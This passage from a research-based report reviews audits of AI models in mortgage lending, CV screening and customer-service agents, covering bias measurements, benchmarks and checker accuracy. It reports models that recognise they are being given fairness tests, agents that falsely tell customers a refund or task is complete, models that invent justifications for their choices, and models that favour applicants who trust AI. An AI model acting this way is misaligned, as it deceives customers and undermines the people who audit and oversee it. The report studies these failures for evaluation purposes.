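When a model refused an application, it also had to choose from nine standard reasons, such as debt, collateral or credit history. Agarwal and colleagues compared these reasons in the pairs where the model had refused both versions. Mistral-7B had almost no gap in its decisions but a large gap in its reasons. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for refusing the minority version and 2.56 for the White version. It listed "Other" for 51.3% of the minority versions and 7.7% of the White ones. A borrower who receives "Other" as a reason cannot tell what to correct or dispute.

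Some of the reasons the models gave had no basis in the application file. The finance-trained Llama cited credit history for 52.6% of refused applications from Black neighbourhoods in Georgia and 45.9% of the matching White versions, although the prompt contained no credit history. Llama-3.1-8B cited collateral more often for minority versions in 13 of the 15 combinations, even though the loan-to-value ratio was identical.

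The researchers also compared the models' reasons with those the real lender had given. They scored each comparison by dividing the number of reasons that appeared on both lists by the number that appeared on either. If the lender cited only debt and the model cited debt, collateral and "Other", the score would be 1/3. With the plain prompt, average scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.40. A lender that copied the models' reasons into its adverse action notices would often give borrowers reasons that its own underwriters would not have given. An audit that checked only approval rates would miss this problem, and Mistral-7B would have passed such an audit.

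### Prompts that state the applicant's race

Earlier lending studies told the model the applicant's race. For *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024) built 6,000 applications from 1,000 real mortgage records by varying race and credit score. According to Agarwal and colleagues, this test found measurable racial disparities in the decisions of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Stating the applicant's race makes the cause of a difference clear but is less realistic, because a lender would not normally put it in the prompt.

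Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, asked five open models what interest rate to offer 197 simulated applicants, each described once as Black and once as White. One prompt gave only the credit score and race. A fuller one added income, loan amount, debts and the loan-to-value ratio. The table shows how much more the models charged Black applicants on average, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point):

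| Model | Credit score and race only | Fuller application |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 32 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 20 | 14 |
| Command R | −97 | 23 |
| Command R+ | 10 | 16 |

Command R charged Black applicants almost a full percentage point less with the short prompt, but more with the fuller one. The extra financial detail shrank the gap for the smaller Llama model but more than doubled it for the larger one, so a lender can't assume that complete financial information will remove bias. With the fuller prompt, four of the five gaps exceed the 6.5 basis points that Cook and Kazinnik cite from a study of human lending decisions.

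They also replaced race with the applicant's university, either Howard, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young, which is overwhelmingly White. With the fuller application, the gaps fell to between 1 and 16 basis points, all against the Howard graduates. This is closer to how race might appear in a real application, but the universities also differ in religion and location, so race may not explain the whole gap.

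### Names on CVs

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested models that rank CVs by how closely their text matches a job description. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites that study as evidence of bias against minority groups, but its own tests mostly found the reverse. When forced to choose between equally qualified candidates, the models generally picked White men least often, though GPT-5 picked each group at nearly the same rate.

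Gao and colleagues found a similar change between an old model and newer ones. They used about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of candidates for each. The model had to reply with one word, yes or no, on whether to call the candidate for a first interview. These are six of the 14 models:

| Model | Only the White name called | Only the Black name called | Gap in percentage points | McNemar's statistic |
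|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | 2.12 for White names | 186 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 381 | 527 | 0.61 for Black names | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | 3.01 for Black names | 143 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | 0.16 for Black names | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | 0.14 for Black names | 0.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 511 | 895 | 1.60 for Black names | 105 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, was also the only one to favour White names significantly. Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black names and four showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 other models tested for gender bias favoured women, one of them by 5.8 points.

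Gao and colleagues suggest that developers changed the direction of the bias when they adjusted newer models to behave better. This is plausible but untested. The trend also starts from a single 2023 model, which is weak evidence about that whole generation. The gaps are small by the four-fifths rule. GPT-3.5-turbo called back about 91% of all candidates, so its gap corresponds to an impact ratio of about 0.98. That gap would still mean about 212 fewer callbacks for every 10,000 applicants with Black names.

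Bias in favour of women or minority applicants is still bias, and an employer can't rely on it to prevent discrimination against them, because its direction changes with the task and the wording of the prompt. The Mistral model that Cook and Kazinnik tested set higher interest rates for Black applicants with low credit scores, but was more confident about approving their loans. When the researchers gave it only the applicant's credit score and race, its rates for Black applicants were 31 basis points higher than for White applicants if they called it "a white loan officer", and 37 basis points lower if they called it a Black loan officer.

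*BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models to rate their agreement with general statements about work. All ten favoured female managers over male ones and older workers over younger ones. The test measured stated opinions, so it doesn't show how a model would score a particular woman's CV.

A model can show no bias on average and yet treat individual names very differently. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four open models on CVs for jobs in India, using surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes and a set of comparison surnames. They found no significant difference overall. But when DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored an orthopaedic surgeon's CV with some qualifications removed, it gave "Rahul Damor", who has one of the disadvantaged surnames, 30 out of 100 and "Rahul Tiwari" 70. The researchers chose this example after seeing the results,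 and in other examples the disadvantaged surname scored higher, so it is better evidence of instability than of caste bias.

### Newer models, and models that recognise the test

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most recent commercial models in these name tests, and the open models Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5. None of the audits covers the strongest models available in December 2026. Vohra and Ravikiran took 12 applications each for jobs, credit and emergency medical care, and gave each application 40 different names. The models rated every version from 1 to 5, gave it a yes or no, and ranked applications in groups of four.

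They planned 36 comparisons by race and gender. About two would be expected to look significant by chance, so they applied a stricter standard to all of them, and none met it. In hiring, applicants with Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher than those with White names, which was not significant under the stricter standard. The yes-or-no decisions for the two groups differed by 0.2 percentage points.

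A null result is informative only if the test could have found a bias, so the researchers planted artificial gaps in one set of rankings. They measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably tell gaps of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. A large name effect is therefore unlikely in these models under these prompts, but a small one is possible.

The two studies differ too much to show that newer models have solved the problem that Agarwal and colleagues found in lending. One used names and credit files, while the other used a neighbourhood's minority percentage and an incomplete application. The models in the mortgage audit were also much smaller. A fair comparison would test the newer models on the same mortgage pairs.

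When four applications were identical except for the names, the models ranked them equally every time. Asked afterwards what the request was for, they described 89% of these sets as tests of fairness or bias. The models may have tied the applications because they recognised a test or because the texts were otherwise identical, and the results don't show which. When the researchers hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, the models called only 2% of the sets bias tests. An employer that tests its tool with obviously matched applications may therefore get a reassuring result that does not hold for ordinary ones.

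Vohra and Ravikiran also caught an error of their own. When they reworded the instructions, applicants with Black names received an average rating of 3.01, compared with 3.43 for White names, because the schedule had assigned the Black names to weaker applications. The difference disappeared when they compared the same applications.

### Whether the better candidate wins

A screening tool could treat every group alike and still choose badly. To test this, Castleman and colleagues started from 186 real job descriptions and had AI models write a CV that met each job's requirements. They then made a stronger or weaker version by adding or removing between one and three qualifications. The models being tested could pick either candidate or decline to choose. Each range below covers CVs written by two different AI models:

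| Model | Picked the stronger CV, one qualification apart | Picked the stronger CV, three apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

Most of the errors were failures to choose between two CVs, which do little harm if a person then reads both. They matter more when the software must fill a shortlist by itself. Average accuracy fell by a further nine percentage points on real CVs that people had posted online, so the figures above are probably optimistic.

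Most of the models also picked a winner in more than 10% of pairs where the candidates were equally qualified. They sometimes justified the choice with a false reason, such as "better formatting" when the two CVs had similar formatting. Castleman and colleagues suspect that developers train models to answer decisively. A manager who reads the justification can't tell that the model had no basis for it.

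When a language model compares two CVs, their order can matter more than their content. Roy and colleagues found that Nemotron-3-Ultra chose the stronger CV 58% more often when it came second, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so 45% more often. When the stronger CV came first, both models picked it less than half the time. Vohra and Ravikiran, by contrast, found a small advantage for the candidate listed first, so an employer can't correct for order with a general rule. The employer can instead show the model each pair in both orders and send the case to a person if the model picks a different candidate each time.

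Asking a model for a score instead of a yes-or-no answer can also change the result. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV, the average score MiniMax-M3 gave it fell from 72.0 to 59.5. But when they asked the same model for a yes or no, it shortlisted both versions every time. Whoever sets up the tool chooses the answer format, and that choice can affect whether an unqualified candidate is shortlisted.

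A model's choice between two applicants can depend on who else applied. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose between two nurses. One had three years' experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care, and the other had six and three. The researchers then added a third nurse, with two and five years, who was worse than the first on both counts. This should not affect the choice between the original two, but it made both models more likely to pick the first. Recruiters show the same effect in experiments. Both models are now old, but the test is easy to repeat on a new one.

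### Applications written by AI

Many applicants now write their applications with the kind of model that screens them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested several language models on 2,245 CVs written by people before generative AI became widespread. The models rewrote the CVs and then compared the versions. Most of them strongly favoured their own versions, even when quality was controlled for. On the paper's measure, the bias against human-written CVs ranged from 67% to 82% across the major models.

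In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their CVs with the same model the employer used for screening were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written CVs. If an applicant with a human-written CV had a 10% chance, one who used the employer's model would have roughly a 12% to 16% chance. The advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting. The models tested were from the GPT-4o generation, and the size of the effect may have changed since.

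In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when every applicant uses AI. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of those models scored the letters, producing 414,000 evaluations. When the evaluators saw only the cover letter, letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest, at 0.45 points above average on a ten-point scale. Letters by a small Llama model that applicants can run free on a laptop scored lowest, at 0.53 points below average.

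When the evaluators also saw the CV, the largest average advantage for any writer fell to 0.12 points. In the worst pairing of writers, 1.8 of every 25 strong candidates still lost out to weaker ones because of which writer produced their letter. The contrast with Xu and colleagues' result is weaker than it looks, because this study had no human-written letters. The study suggests that an employer can reduce the effect by always giving the model the CV when it scores a cover letter.

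Applicants' attitudes to AI can affect their chances too. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) rewrote the opening paragraph of 566 real CVs so that the same candidate sounded trusting of AI, sceptical of it or neutral. The sceptical version was professional in tone and stressed checking AI output and keeping people in charge of decisions. When comparing the trusting and sceptical versions, all seven models chose the trusting one more often. Its share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 42 to 81 percentage points.

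The models consistently penalised scepticism about AI, but trust in AI did not always help. The trusting version led the neutral one by 37 points with GPT-4o but trailed it by 34 with Gemini 3 Flash. Differences in qualifications mattered more when the researchers compared different candidates. An employer that screens this way may be turning away the people most inclined to check its software.

### Instructions against bias

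The cheapest remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. Agarwal and colleagues tried three such instructions in their mortgage audit. One told the model to obey US fair-lending law, another to judge only the applicant's finances and ignore the neighbourhood, and a third to act as an examiner who checks lenders for discrimination. The table gives the average gap in refusal rates between minority and White versions, in percentage points:

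| Model | No instruction | Obey the law | Ignore the neighbourhood | Act as an examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 10.3 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Finance-trained Llama | 8.8 | 9.2 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 6.8 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.8 |

No instruction helped all four models. The instruction to ignore the neighbourhood more than halved the gap for Llama-3.1-8B, but the model also began to cite credit history more often for minority versions in 10 of the 15 combinations. When told to obey the law, Qwen2.5-7B gave minority applicants fewer specific reasons and used "Other" more often. For Black neighbourhoods in Illinois, it used "Other" in 68.1% of refusals, compared with 41.7% for the matching White versions. The researchers put every prompt into one fixed format that was not the models' own, which may have weakened the instructions. A lender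 would therefore have to repeat the test on its own system.

Instructions have also had mixed success against other biases. Warning models about inferior third candidates did not remove the effect that Valkanova and Yordanov found. Mao and colleagues report that standard anti-bias prompts only partly reduced the penalty for scepticism about AI, and that asking the model to separate the candidate's attitude from their merits worked better. Xu and colleagues told models to ignore who had written a CV, and separately had the evaluator vote alongside smaller models that were worse at recognising their own writing. These measures cut the preference for AI-written CVs over human ones by 17% to 63%.

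Cook and Kazinnik argue that a prompt may hide a bias without removing it, so they changed the model's internal processing. A language model turns its input into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer to produce an answer. Cook and Kazinnik found a pattern in these numbers that corresponds to race and added a counteracting pattern while the model was running. This reduced the racial gap in interest rates by 33% on average, and by up to 70%, without impairing the model's overall performance. The method requires access to the model's internal numbers, which a lender has if it runs an open model on its own computers. A lender that uses a closed model over the internet can change only what it sends to the model.

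## Tests of the answers AI gives to customers

A chatbot's answer about refunds is easier to assess than a hiring score, because researchers can check it against the company's policy. Most tests of chatbots' answers use simulated customers and invented companies, but auditors and a consumer body have also tested chatbots that the public uses.

### Where an answer goes wrong

The chatbot that promised the shopper 30 days retrieved company documents and generated a reply from them. Some newer systems use an AI agent, a model that can also take actions. Developers connect the model to tools, which are commands that look up an order, change a booking or issue a refund, and the model chooses which ones to use.

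Retrieval fails when the right document is missing or out of date. Government auditors asked Charlie, the Canada Revenue Agency's tax chatbot, about both personal and business taxes, but it contained only general information about personal income tax, according to the Auditor General's testimony on openparliament.ca. In its briefing for the *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), the agency promised to expand the chatbot's source material from 6,000 web pages to more than 18,000.

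A model can also find the right document and draw the wrong conclusion. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated bank customer who wants the highest interest rate on her savings. Some of the bank's documents advertise a bonus for savers who take out a certain credit card, but another account pays more without any bonus. Many agents recommended the bonus, although the documents contained everything needed to work out the better answer.

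If the documents don't cover a question, the model may invent a policy. In 2025, for example, a support bot told customers of Cursor, a maker of programming software, about a restriction that did not exist.

AI agents that can use tools can also make wrong payments. In one of Shi and colleagues' tasks, a customer disputes a card payment and the bank's system lists the dispute as under review. The customer then claims that the bank has approved the dispute and asks for the money. Many agents paid without checking. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation among the customer service agents they tested, though the newest models broke rules much less often.

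### Benchmarks for service agents

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known family of tests, *τ-bench*. One language model plays a customer of an airline or a shop, and the agent being tested has a written policy and a set of tools. After the conversation, a program checks whether the company's database is in the state it should be in. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed fewer than half of the tasks.

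A later version, τ²-bench, added a telecoms company. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that in some tasks the agent must refuse a customer's request that the policy forbids, while in others it must make the correct change. Leading models now routinely complete more than 80% of the airline, retail and telecoms tasks on the first attempt, according to *τ-knowledge*, from Sierra, which developed the benchmark.

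Shi and colleagues built a harder test around an invented bank with 698 documents. On average, each of its 97 tasks requires information from 18.6 documents and 9.5 uses of a tool, and the agent can discover some of the tools only by reading about them. In March 2026 the best agent, running on GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the tasks. Sierra later reported 37.4% for GPT-5.5. The highest score in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* is 51.3%, for Qwen3.8 Max, with Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 less than a percentage point behind. The testers gave the agents different search tools, which may account for part of the improvement.

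Even the best agent fails almost half of these tasks. This error rate doesn't apply to ordinary chatbots, because answering a question about returning a coat may require only one document.

Mistakes in the benchmark also cause some failures. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 original airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) gives an example from τ²-bench in which a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks what her other flights cost. The agent correctly added $402 and $306 to get $708, but it failed because the answer key gave $1,628, which included the reservations she had cancelled.

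A check of the final database can make an agent look better than it is, too. If a US bank requires written confirmation of an error that a customer reports by phone, it must tell the customer so and give an address. An agent can file the dispute correctly and never mention this. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CXBench*, tested seven models on 120 tasks in banking, insurance, healthcare and three other regulated fields, and checked both the result and the steps the agent took to reach it:

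| | Conversations | Share of 840 |
|---|---|---|
| Right result | 582 | 69.3% |
| Right result and all required steps | 116 | 13.8% |
| Right result but a required step missing or wrong | 466 | 55.5% |

In banking, agents reached the right result 94.3% of the time, but they both reached it and followed the required process only 5.7% of the time. The standard is strict, because a single breach, however minor, fails the conversation. The researchers drew the rules from the regulations and software engineers reviewed them, so a failed check is not a legal finding. Still, a company that checked only the final result would have counted 582 successes across the six fields, and the agent broke at least one process rule in 466 of them (80%).

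### Success on one attempt and on eight

Language models can answer the same question differently each time. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt, independently of the others, its chance of succeeding on all of k attempts is

pass^k = p^k

For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%.

Real tasks vary in difficulty, however. An agent that always completes 90 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 10 also has a 90% success rate, and it keeps that rate over eight attempts. To allow for this, researchers calculate pass^k for each task separately and then take the average. The banking benchmark shows where real agents fall between these extremes:

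| Agent | One attempt | All four, if every task were equally hard | All four, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24.7% | 0.4% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 2.0% | 20.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, given the right documents | 39.7% | 2.5% | 26.8% |

The agents complete some tasks reliably and fail others every time, so they do far better than the simple formula predicts. But each agent fails to repeat a third or more of its successes.

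A customer usually asks once, so her risk depends on how often the AI answers correctly on a single attempt. Results over repeated attempts matter more to the company, because they show how far it can trust a trial before launch. If a tester asks about refunds once and gets the right answer, the next customer with the same question may still get a wrong one.

Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times with 15 models and scored each task's consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. In the online results, Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the most accurate agent succeeded 83.1% of the time and had an average consistency of 0.77. Another agent succeeded 78.5% of the time but averaged only 0.50 for consistency. A third succeeded just 32.1% of the time but averaged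 0.69, mostly because it failed consistently.

The wording of a request can also affect accuracy. When the researchers rephrased the instructions without changing their meaning, agents kept between 74% and 100% of their original accuracy.

### What chatbots tell the public

For *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), the Office of the Auditor General of Canada tested Charlie, the tax agency's chatbot, on six questions. Charlie answered two correctly, while publicly available AI tools answered five correctly. Six questions are too few for a precise estimate, so Charlie's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 70%, and that of the other tools from about 44% to 97%.

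The agency has since replaced this version of Charlie with one based on generative AI. iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025) reports that the agency measured an accuracy of about 90% before release, but said it could not confirm the accuracy in real use without reviewing every interaction. A random sample of conversations would be enough to estimate it.

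The auditors also tested the agency's human staff with 167 phone calls. Staff gave accurate answers to 17% of general questions about individual tax, 54% of those about business tax and 56% of those about benefits. They did better in a sample of recorded real calls, with accuracy on general questions between 50% and 89%. Charlie's poor result doesn't show that a caller would have learned more from a person.

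In the UK, the consumer organisation Which? asked each of six general AI tools 40 questions about money, law, health, consumer rights and travel. Experts rated the answers for accuracy, clarity, usefulness, relevance and ethical responsibility, and combined the ratings into a score out of 100. TechRound lists the results, which range from 71% for Perplexity to 55% for Meta AI, with ChatGPT at 64%. The scores measure overall quality, not the percentage of answers that were correct.

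One question deliberately included a mistake, asking how to invest a £25,000 annual ISA allowance when the most a person can pay into these tax-free accounts each year is £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error and gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax rules, according to National Technology News' *Which? research finds AI tools giving ‘inaccurate and risky advice’*. The tools also misread some of the reputable sources they cited. Which? found that Google's AI summaries did better than its Gemini chatbot on law and health, but worse on money and consumer rights.

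These general tools don't work from a particular company's policies, so their test results don't transfer directly to a bank's or retailer's own chatbot. The evidence about company chatbots is weaker. Iceclog's *UK Retail AI Chatbots Frequently Provide Wrong Customer Information* describes an analysis in which nearly two-thirds of UK high street retailers' chatbots gave inaccurate or incomplete information about things like returns, delivery and stock. This figure is second-hand, and it counts chatbots rather than answers, so it could include both a chatbot that made one mistake in fifty answers and one that was wrong every time.

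### Customers who use another language

A service agent may also make more mistakes for some customers than for others. *SEATauBench* (2026) tested GPT-5 mini as an airline agent in 150 conversations in each of six languages, and counted those in which the agent made a critical error:

| Customer's language | Conversations with a critical error | Share |
|---|---|---|
| English | 81 | 54% |
| Indonesian | 88 | 59% |
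| Chinese | 90 | 60% |
| Vietnamese | 93 | 62% |
| Filipino | 94 | 63% |
| Thai | 105 | 70% |

Results were worse in every other language than in English, but only the gap for Thai is too large to attribute to chance (z is about 2.9). The simulated customer also made slightly more critical errors in Thai (42, compared with 38 in English), which may explain a little of the difference. A language model classified all the errors, and it may be less accurate in some languages. GPT-5 mini is a small and fairly old model, so the size of the gap may be different in current models.

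Scores from English benchmarks may not hold for people who write in a dialect either. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated customers don't reproduce local or colloquial language, or imperfect grammar. A company could adapt the paired test from hiring by sending its chatbot the same complaint in standard English and in dialect, or under two different names, and comparing the refunds it offers. The company would need to send each version many times, because the chatbot's answers vary even when the complaint is identical.

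### Do the usual safeguards work?

The most common safeguard is to have the model answer from company documents. Shi and colleagues measured how much access to documents helps:

| What the agent had | Tasks completed on one attempt |
|---|---|
| No documents | about 2% on average |
| All 698 documents at once | about 12% for the best models |
| A way to search the documents | 17% to 19% on average, depending on the method |
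| Only the documents it needed | 32% on average |

Documents help, but the agent still failed in two-thirds of attempts when it had exactly the right ones. It did worse when given all the documents at once than when it could search them, so a company can't solve the problem by giving the model its whole archive. The experiment did not separately test telling the agent to use only the documents.

Another safeguard is a second model that checks the first. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 τ²-bench conversations for cases where the agent told the customer that a job was done when it was not. For example, an agent might write that it has refunded $686 to the customer's card when the database has no record of a refund. This happened in 45% of failed airline conversations and 47% of failed retail ones, or about one in ten of all conversations in those two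 fields.

Advani then had five language models judge whether the agent had succeeded. A checker's score is the chance that it finds a randomly chosen false claim more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect checker scores 1. No model exceeded 0.65, even with a checklist or the full description of the task, because the models tended to take a confident closing message as proof of success. A much simpler program scored 0.83 after learning from labelled examples which words tend to accompany false claims.

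Yu and colleagues had better results with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which checked each conversation against a list of requirements for that task. An expert reviewed 120 conversations and found that 93 broke a rule. The model caught 83 of these and wrongly failed 4 of the 27 compliant ones. But the researchers had used the same conversations to refine the model's instructions, so it would probably do worse on new ones. Ordinary software can look up whether a refund exists before the customer sees the message, without either kind of checker.

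False claims of success were much rarer in the telecoms tasks, at 3% of failures. Customers carry out some of the steps themselves in these tasks and can see whether they worked. This suggests that it helps to give customers something they can check, though telecoms tasks also differ from airline and retail ones in other ways.

Some systems ask the customer to confirm the details before they submit a request. Yu and colleagues compared this with having the agent submit requests itself. Excluding the checks on submission, 20.8% of conversations passed with the confirmation step and 18.3% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Confirmation can stop an agent from disputing the wrong payment, but there is no sign that it makes the agent more likely to give a required notice.

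A company can hand difficult cases to staff only if it can tell which cases are difficult. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task. In the Princeton HAL results, the most accurate agent had only a 0.68 chance of rating a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, and the other agents ranged from 0.42 to 0.75. If a company hands over only the conversations in which the agent reports low confidence, many wrong answers will therefore still reach customers.

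The customer could ask to speak to a person, if the company offers that option. In 2025 the Dutch data protection authority warned that companies often redirect dissatisfied customers to another chatbot, SpaceDaily reported. Staff may also give wrong answers, as the Canadian phone tests showed.

A disclaimer doesn't change the answer, so it can help only if it prompts customers to check. Researchers could test this by showing the disclaimer to some customers and not others, then counting how many in each group look up the policy. The closest evidence is Skitka's flight experiment, where the on-screen "Verify" prompt made no significant difference. Shoppers have even less reason to check, since they expect a retailer to know its own returns policy.

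### Two thousand wrong answers a month

Suppose a retailer's chatbot handles 100,000 conversations a month and gives a wrong answer in 2% of them, misinforming 2,000 customers. Most of them will never complain, because they don't notice the mistake or they give up on a small refund. If 5% complain, the retailer receives 100 complaints a month, and a manager who judges the chatbot by complaints will believe it is wrong once in 1,000 conversations instead of once in 50.

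The Canadian tax agency's phone lines show how far errors can outnumber complaints. Staff answered about 10.4 million calls in the 2024–25 financial year, and the agency received at most about 4,500 complaints about the service. Auditors checked recorded calls and found that staff were wrong at least 2% of the time on every type of question. If that rate held across all answered calls, about 208,000 would have contained an error, at least 46 for every complaint. Many of the complaints may have been about something other than wrong answers, such as waiting times.

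The retailer would learn much more by checking a random sample of 1,000 conversations. It would expect to find about 20 wrong answers, enough to place the true error rate between roughly 1% and 3%. Checking each conversation for two minutes would take one person about 33 hours in total. A sample of 100 would be much less informative, because it would have a 13% chance of containing no errors.

The retailer's best next step depends on the cause of the wrong answers. If most come from one outdated returns page, an employee can correct the page and search the transcripts for everyone who received the old policy. If the model gives wrong answers at random from accurate documents, there is no single page to fix, and the retailer has to check far more conversations to find the other misinformed customers. In either case, correcting the system doesn't help customers who have already acted on a wrong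 answer unless someone contacts them. The Canadian auditors found a case in which the tax agency's reviewers had identified an error in a call, but nobody had corrected the information given to the caller.

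## Records of hiring and lending systems in use

Researchers can analyse records of real decisions, or run an experiment inside a company that is hiring, to learn who actually applies for a job and whether anyone overrules the software when it marks an applicant down. Tests with invented applicants can't show either. But real applicants differ in many ways at once, so it is often hard to tell what caused a gap between two groups.

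### Four million job applications

Bommasani and colleagues obtained the records of pymetrics, a vendor that scores applicants on how they play online games. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The pymetrics tools are statistical classifiers, not language models, so the results don't carry over directly to software that reads CVs.

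About 40% of applicants had stated their race. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio is 52.5 / 58.3 = 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold. In an earlier pooled analysis of this kind, pymetrics researchers had found nothing that would prompt scrutiny.

Bommasani and colleagues then calculated the ratio separately for each position where at least 30 applicants had stated their race. They counted a position as showing adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Because they tested hundreds of positions, they also applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%.

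| Group | Recommended overall | Ratio to White rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

After correction, 82 of the 772 positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants. The same method flagged only 4 of 877 positions for White applicants, so chance is a poor explanation for the 82. Adverse impact against Black applicants also varied by occupation, affecting 16.7% of computing and mathematical positions but only 3.1% of sales positions.

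### How pooling hides a disparity

Suppose ten positions each attract 100 Black and 100 White applicants. In nine of them the software recommends 57 Black and 60 White applicants, and in the tenth it recommends 30 and 60. The pooled recommendation rates are 54.3% for Black applicants and 60% for White applicants. Because the gap is small in nine positions, the pooled ratio is 0.905, although the ratio in the tenth position is only 0.5.

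Opposite biases can also cancel out, as with the software that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses. But dilution probably matters more in the pymetrics records, because few positions showed adverse impact against White applicants.

Black applicants sent 39,986 applications to the 82 positions, or 25.9% of their applications, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of these positions. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary of the study, gives the 26% as a share of applicants, but in the paper it is a share of applications. If the software had recommended Black applicants to these positions at the same rate as the most favoured group, it would have recommended another 11,513 of their applications, more than a quarter of the total they sent there. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants is another 29,320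 recommended applications.

These numbers may be too low, since most applicants did not state their race and many positions had too few who did to analyze. They don't prove that any employer broke the law, because the games may have been a valid test for the job, and Bommasani and colleagues could not measure this. But an employer that relied on the vendor's pooled figure would not have learned that its vacancy was one of the 82. Official guidance on New York City's bias audit law appears to allow this kind of pooling across employers.

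*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment research, describes the same effect in an audit by Galdón-Clavell of a public employment service that used a partly automated process. In about 497,000 records matching candidates to vacancies from 2017 to 2022, overall parity hid disparities by salary, by age and among people who belonged to more than one disadvantaged group.

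### Rejected everywhere

When two employers use the same screening vendor, an applicant who fails one employer's screening has less reason to hope that the other will judge her differently. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 pymetrics models that more than one employer used, so an applicant to two employers that shared a model would get the same score from both. Even where the models differed, pymetrics reused each applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad session could count against her in every application pymetrics screened during that time.

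Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received a "do not recommend" for all of them, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If the decisions were independent and every position had the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the expected shares would be about 3% (0.418⁴) and about 0.02%. Bommasani and colleagues made a more exact comparison using each position's own rejection rate, and found that at every number of applications there was more repeated rejection than independence would produce.

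Bommasani and colleagues also ran the calculation on an earlier study by Kline, Rose and Walters, who had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that study, the share of applicants whom every company ignored matched the share expected if the companies had decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest that the excess in the pymetrics records may be a feature of centralised screening.

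The comparison is less convincing than it looks because Kline and colleagues made their invented applicants about equally appealing, which left employers few real differences to agree on. Real applicants differ, so employers who judged them separately would often reject the same people. Suppose half of all applicants face a 20% chance of rejection at each position and the other half a 64% chance. The average is 42%, close to the pymetrics figure, but about 8% of applicants would be rejected four times in a row even if no employers shared a vendor. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure applicants' quality and that this affects their finding on repeated rejection, but not the one on racial disparity.

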